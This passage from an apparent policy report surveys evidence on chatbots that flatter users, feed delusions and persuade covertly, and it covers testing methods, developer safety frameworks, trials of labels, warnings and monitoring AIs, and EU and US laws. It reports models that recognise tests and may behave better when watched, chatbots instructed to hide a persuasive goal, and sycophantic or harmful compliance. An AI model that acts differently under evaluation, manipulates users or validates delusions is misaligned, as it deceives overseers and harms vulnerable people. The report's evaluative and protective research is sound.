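Another weakness is that most testers connect to models through an API, a channel meant for programmers, whereas the public uses an app with its own instructions and safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help one-fortieth as often. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The comparison used only 14 conversations for each combination of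 model and channel.

When Transluce tested newer models, it found that apps weren't generally safer than APIs, except that they displayed banners with crisis resources. But it could test GPT-4o only through the API, because OpenAI had removed it from the app. The rates of 69% to 82% for older models may therefore exaggerate how badly the public versions behaved, and so how much models have improved. Much of the improvement is probably real, since Kirgis and colleagues tested the app and found that ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviours were a third as intense as GPT-4o's.

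A result can also go out of date without anyone announcing a new model. In August 2025, harmful behaviours in ChatGPT-5's API version outweighed protective ones about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, the ratio had reversed.

Finally, a model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that it might be in a test in about 13% of automated test conversations. In one, it told the simulated user that it was probably being tested to see whether it would validate whatever they said. This recognition is harder to detect when the model doesn't mention it, and more capable models may be better at spotting the oddities of a simulated user. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem because people wrote the messages.

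So no single score deserves much trust, and *DelusionEval* warns that a good score isn't evidence that a model is clinically safe. But tests with simulated users, with a fixed script and with replayed conversations all found that Gemini 2.5 Pro readily went along with delusions. These tests have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

### Could a good simulator teach manipulation?

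In a 2026 essay on cognitive security, Steinhardt called for realistic simulations of AI's effects on people, alongside large studies with human participants. In the replies, one reader objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show how to use AI to affect them. Another thought the hardest part would be designing a test that detects dangerous effects but that nobody can use to train a more manipulative model.

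Steinhardt agreed that this was an important concern, but replied that a simulated user only has to be realistic enough to bring out the chatbot's usual behaviour in a short conversation, and needn't reproduce the effects of months of use on a person. An unscrupulous company could use simulated users to train a chatbot to get the reactions it wanted, but it could already do this with real users. Outside evaluators have few or no users of their own, so simulation helps them more than it helps large companies.

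This answer is strong for a company with a billion users but weaker for a scammer or a political campaign with none. In the Levers experiments, a model that predicted changes of opinion made even a small chatbot more persuasive, but the model first had to be trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. If someone published an equally accurate simulator, anyone could get the same benefit without paying for the conversations.

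The risk depends on what the simulator can predict. A simulator that imitates a distressed person's messages can expose a chatbot's failings without revealing which reply would change a real person's mind. A simulator of voters or customers is more dangerous if its reactions match those of real people, though El and Zou's experiments suggest that models can learn to deceive even from an unvalidated one. This distinction may soon matter in practice, because Transluce plans to release its testing tools publicly by the end of 2026 and hopes to adapt its approach to manipulation and political persuasion.

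### Where developers draw the line

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and additional harm "at severe scale" would be a reasonably likely result. Before releasing such a model, the company has to review a detailed case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

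The definition contains no numbers, so deciding whether a model has reached the level takes a lot of judgement. The company's experiments with people can't show what would happen if someone used a model against millions. In March 2026, King still called the level "exploratory". The next month, version 3.1 of the framework added lower "tracked" levels in certain domains, to catch less extreme risks earlier. The announcement doesn't name the domains.

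Google DeepMind, the company with a threshold for manipulation, also made the model that complied with almost any request in FAR.AI's test. The two are compatible because the threshold concerns how much harm a model's abilities could do, whereas FAR.AI tested whether the model would refuse. King notes that Google DeepMind separately tests its safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism. Developers need both kinds of test, since a very persuasive model that refuses harmful requests may be safer than a less persuasive one that complies with them all.

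OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, removing persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four tracked risks, and the company later rated GPT-4o as a borderline medium risk in that category. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracked a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

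The experiments on opinion give this decision some support, since most of the effect of one conversation wore off within a year. But harm that builds up slowly would be unlikely to meet the last condition, even if it eventually became irreversible. The alternative measures also deal mainly with misuse by customers and outsiders, and would do little if OpenAI itself gave its chatbot a political slant. In October 2025, the company did add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard checks before a release.

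Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its safety policy because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood. It does report tests of related behaviour in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. For the Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, an AI auditor set up situations and played the users in them, and a judge model scored how often Claude flattered the user, encouraged delusions or deceived people. These scores show whether a new model behaves better than the last one, but not how far it could change people's beliefs if someone used it for that purpose.

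## Trials of protective measures, and the laws in force

Tests before release can't catch everything, so people also need protection while they use a chatbot. A protective measure can prepare the person, change how the chatbot behaves, or add something to the setting, such as a second AI that comments on the conversation. The evidence on labels and warnings is the strongest, because researchers can easily add them to an ordinary persuasion experiment.

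### Labels and warnings

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label didn't make the message less persuasive. The difference between labelled and unlabelled messages was 0.11 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

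A label on a live chatbot did no better. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its persuasive goal (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the European Union's design, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

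| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label, but they did learn from the instructions what someone was using the AI for.

Even a vague warning can have this effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The absolute reduction was only about two points on a 100-point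 scale, because the chatbots in the larger experiment hadn't changed people's opinions much. People may also stop noticing a warning they see before every chat.

Warnings did less in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked frequent readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When a search engine listed these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% chose one. Warning people about the promotion and marking the books "Sponsored" lowered that share only to 55.5%. The drop wasn't statistically significant, although a true reduction of 12 points would also fit the data.

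People who disagree with a policy have an opinion to defend, whereas someone looking for a book may have no reason to refuse a suggestion. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others. If prior opinions explain the difference, warnings will protect people least when they have not yet formed a view.

### What a warning costs

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and had it talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from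 that party.

This notice weakened ChatGPT's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the notice wrote more and argued more than the control group, so they were still paying attention. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's corrections could therefore weaken their effect by calling the chatbot biased.

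Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points toward the truth in eight conversations out of 10, and 10 points away from it in the other two. They end up six points closer to the truth on average. A warning that halved every shift would leave them only three points closer. A warning like this improves accuracy only if more than half of the persuasive conversations are misleading.

Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they didn't test whether it also made people reject good corrections. Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigners. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Some of this reaction was deserved, because the instructions included an order to conceal the goal. A health agency that openly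 used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get a milder reaction but could still lose some influence.

### Practice and a second AI

Another approach is to show people weak examples of manipulation in advance, as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. The psychologist William McGuire developed this "inoculation" theory in 1961, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it to teach people about AI. In the largest field experiment it describes, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers became about five percentage points better at recognising the techniques.

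Recognising manipulation doesn't guarantee that someone will resist it, however. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer each of them 10 times. For example, it spoke warmly of a hotel that was dearer and had lower ratings than another one nearby. The experiment compared five groups:

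- The control group had no protection and went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time.
- Two groups read a briefing about manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. Neither did significantly better than the control group.
- A fourth group had a second AI that monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a message that people could dismiss. They went along with the chatbot 53.7% of the time.
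- A fifth group had the same dog but had to write a reply before continuing. Their rate was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from that of the control group or the fourth group.

Timely warnings therefore look more promising than advance practice. But each group had only 30 people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the briefings. The dog may also have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad. Four-fifths of participants never reported a manipulative message, though a button for doing so was always available. Participants reported flattery only 4% of the time and went along with the suggestion that followed it 77% of the time.

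A second AI that monitors a chatbot has to read private conversations, unless it runs on the user's own device, and its mistakes can steer people away from accurate information. Users also have to leave it switched on, and someone who believes their chatbot is divine may not want to. But the second AI needn't be more capable than the chatbot. Luthra's finding that models criticise delusional claims in isolation but affirm them in conversation suggests that a fresh copy of the same model, shown only the latest claim, might be enough. A second AI can also correct false beliefs after they form, as in the experiment where a corrective conversation undid new conspiracy beliefs.

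### Changing the chatbot

A better-behaved chatbot can protect users without their having to notice anything. In Anthropic's tests, a new Claude model flattered users about their relationships half as often as its predecessor, which suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy. It is less clear how much this helps people. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a neutral chatbot were only slightly more satisfied with their social lives than users of a sycophantic one. Developers that remove flattery also risk losing customers, since many people in the same research preferred the flattering version.

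Long conversations need separate attention because chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier mistakes. OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Research on computer-security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, suggests that people gradually stop noticing repeated messages, although varying the messages' appearance slows this. OpenAI could measure the benefit of its reminders by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing, for example, how the two groups slept.

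On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. For example, a model that helps someone compare job offers may take into account that they once asked for predictable hours, but it should say so and let them correct it. A user can ask for a particular political perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it.

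The document is also meant to avoid paternalism. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, approves of much of the document but complains that many of its examples are easy cases, which don't teach a model what to do in hard ones. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets can later explicitly cancel that instruction. Mowshowitz wants users to be able to make cancelling harder.

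His suggestion matters more for mental illness than for sweets. While well, someone with bipolar disorder might ask a chatbot to refuse late-night conversations about a special mission they believe they have when manic. If they could cancel the request during a manic episode, it would fail when they needed it, but if they couldn't, the chatbot would be overruling an adult who might be well.

The new Model Spec gives outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to. It isn't evidence that anyone is better protected, because OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow it.

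### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright, and according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page the ban took effect in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the four conditions that a practice must meet:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
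3. The techniques substantially distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it need not be intended. Regulators should consider how severe, widespread and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the victims are. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

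These conditions exclude much of what earlier sections described. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books changed many people's choices, but choosing a different e-book doesn't cause significant harm. A chatbot with a hidden political slant could influence an election without clearly harming any particular voter. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that political targeting may affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the legal sense. When a chatbot feeds a delusion, the harm is obvious, but regulators would have to show a plausible causal link, and psychiatrists often can't tell whether the chatbot or the illness came first. Under the guidelines, false answers that a model produces by mistake also don't break the ban if the company has warned users about them.

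Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harmful results of manipulation and the harm of the process itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to reason even if it does them no further harm. The Act mainly covers the results. A ban on the process would protect people earlier but would be hard to enforce. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the model that looked for manipulative cues often disagreed with ordinary people about the harder examples, so a company could reasonably object to a large fine based on such a judgement.

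The Act also applies to the models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply, including by assessing whether a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the ban, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The code is better suited to addressing propaganda than the slow effects of a companion chatbot on one lonely user.

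Chatbots in the EU have also had to identify themselves as AI since August. This is valuable because it stops companies passing off a machine as a person, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that it won't make chatbots less persuasive. The two researchers see a better model in the EU's separate rules for political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain any targeting. A similar rule for chatbots would work only if regulators could check that companies had disclosed the real instructions they gave their chatbots.

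The newest European ban, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who haven't consented, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The ban depends on what a system produces, so regulators don't have to prove that the system distorted anyone's judgement. It also removes one tool for controlling what people do, because such images can be used for blackmail.

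### Companion chatbots in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's (SB 243) followed in January 2026. Both focus on suicide and on making sure users know they aren't talking to a person.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those designed to simulate a continuing human relationship | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations |
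| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing suicide-related content and referring users to crisis services |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | For everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | For anyone who might otherwise be misled |
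| Extra rules for minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker designed it for, so it may well cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. Both laws exclude customer-service bots.

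The rules on suicide address a failure that appears in several lawsuits, and requiring a procedure is easier to enforce than banning a state of mind. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. The reminders will probably do less. Few teenagers chat for three hours straight, according to OpenAI's figures, and someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see a reminder. The reminders may not help people with delusions much either, because someone can believe that a chatbot is sentient without mistaking it for a human.

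Neither law prohibits chatbots from flattering users, confirming their delusions or steering their political views. Earlier drafts of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed these restrictions before passing the bill.

### Steinhardt's proposals

Steinhardt wants governments to focus on developers. He proposes independent evaluations of cognitive-security risks, transparency about what companies reward during training and how their models behave in long conversations, and clearer liability for the harm AI causes. He thinks these measures are politically realistic because child-safety campaigners, the main group that blocked a 10-year moratorium on American states' AI laws, want many of the same things. In Belgium, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein have called for a coalition of organisations to protect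 cognitive security, modelled on the one that protects software from AI-driven attacks (VUB has a summary).

Transparency about training would give users information that warnings can't, such as whether the developer rewarded the chatbot for accuracy or for keeping people talking. Users can't reliably work this out from the chatbot's replies. Independent evaluation would also help, because much of the best evidence on real conversations comes from companies judging their own products. But evaluators would need access to intimate conversations, or would have to rely on simulated users and volunteers.

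Liability is the hardest of the three. Clearer rules could spare families from arguing over whether a chatbot counts as a product, but families would still have to show that it contributed to a death or an illness. A law could make this easier by holding companies responsible if they ignored warning signs they had detected, but it would have to avoid rewarding companies for not looking for those signs. Companies that feared lawsuits might also make chatbots end difficult conversations early, leaving some distressed people with nobody to talk to.

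### Who decides which influence is illegitimate?

Protection can itself become a way of controlling people. One reader of Steinhardt's essay described an acquaintance who stopped spending four hours a day on ChatGPT once his anxiety about romance had gone. The reader asked whether every AI should detect insecurity and end the conversation. Such a rule would take the choice away from many adults who were coping well. Warnings and tools that people can switch off are less intrusive, but they help least when someone's judgement is impaired. Stronger limits are easier to justify for children, and for adults who chose them in advance.

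Free-speech protections are a more serious obstacle in the United States. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say to users. In May 2025 the judge declined to rule, at that stage of the case, that the chatbots' output was speech. Even if courts eventually decide that it isn't, people who use chatbots to campaign have free-speech rights of their own. A law against choosing true facts that favour one side would restrict ordinary politics, because newspaper editorials and election leaflets do this too. Compulsory disclosure is a milder measure, but courts can still strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in 1995 with an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets.

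Someone also has to judge what counts as manipulation or bias, and that person may have a stake in the answer. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government, while some prominent Democrats have criticised AI systems for racial and gender bias. Either side could use a broad power over AI influence to impose its own slant. Companies have the same problem. OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons not to train its models to decide for themselves which instructions they should obey. Doing so would impose the company's moral views on everyone else, but OpenAI still writes the rules that take priority over its users' instructions.

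Rules about concealment reduce this problem, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot had a hidden sponsor or goal without deciding which opinions are correct. They would cover the slanted adviser and the secret advertisement, but not a chatbot that flatters someone into a delusion, since nobody gave it a goal that a company could disclose. To address that case, regulators would have to set standards for how chatbots respond to people who may be ill, and would need clinicians to help write them.
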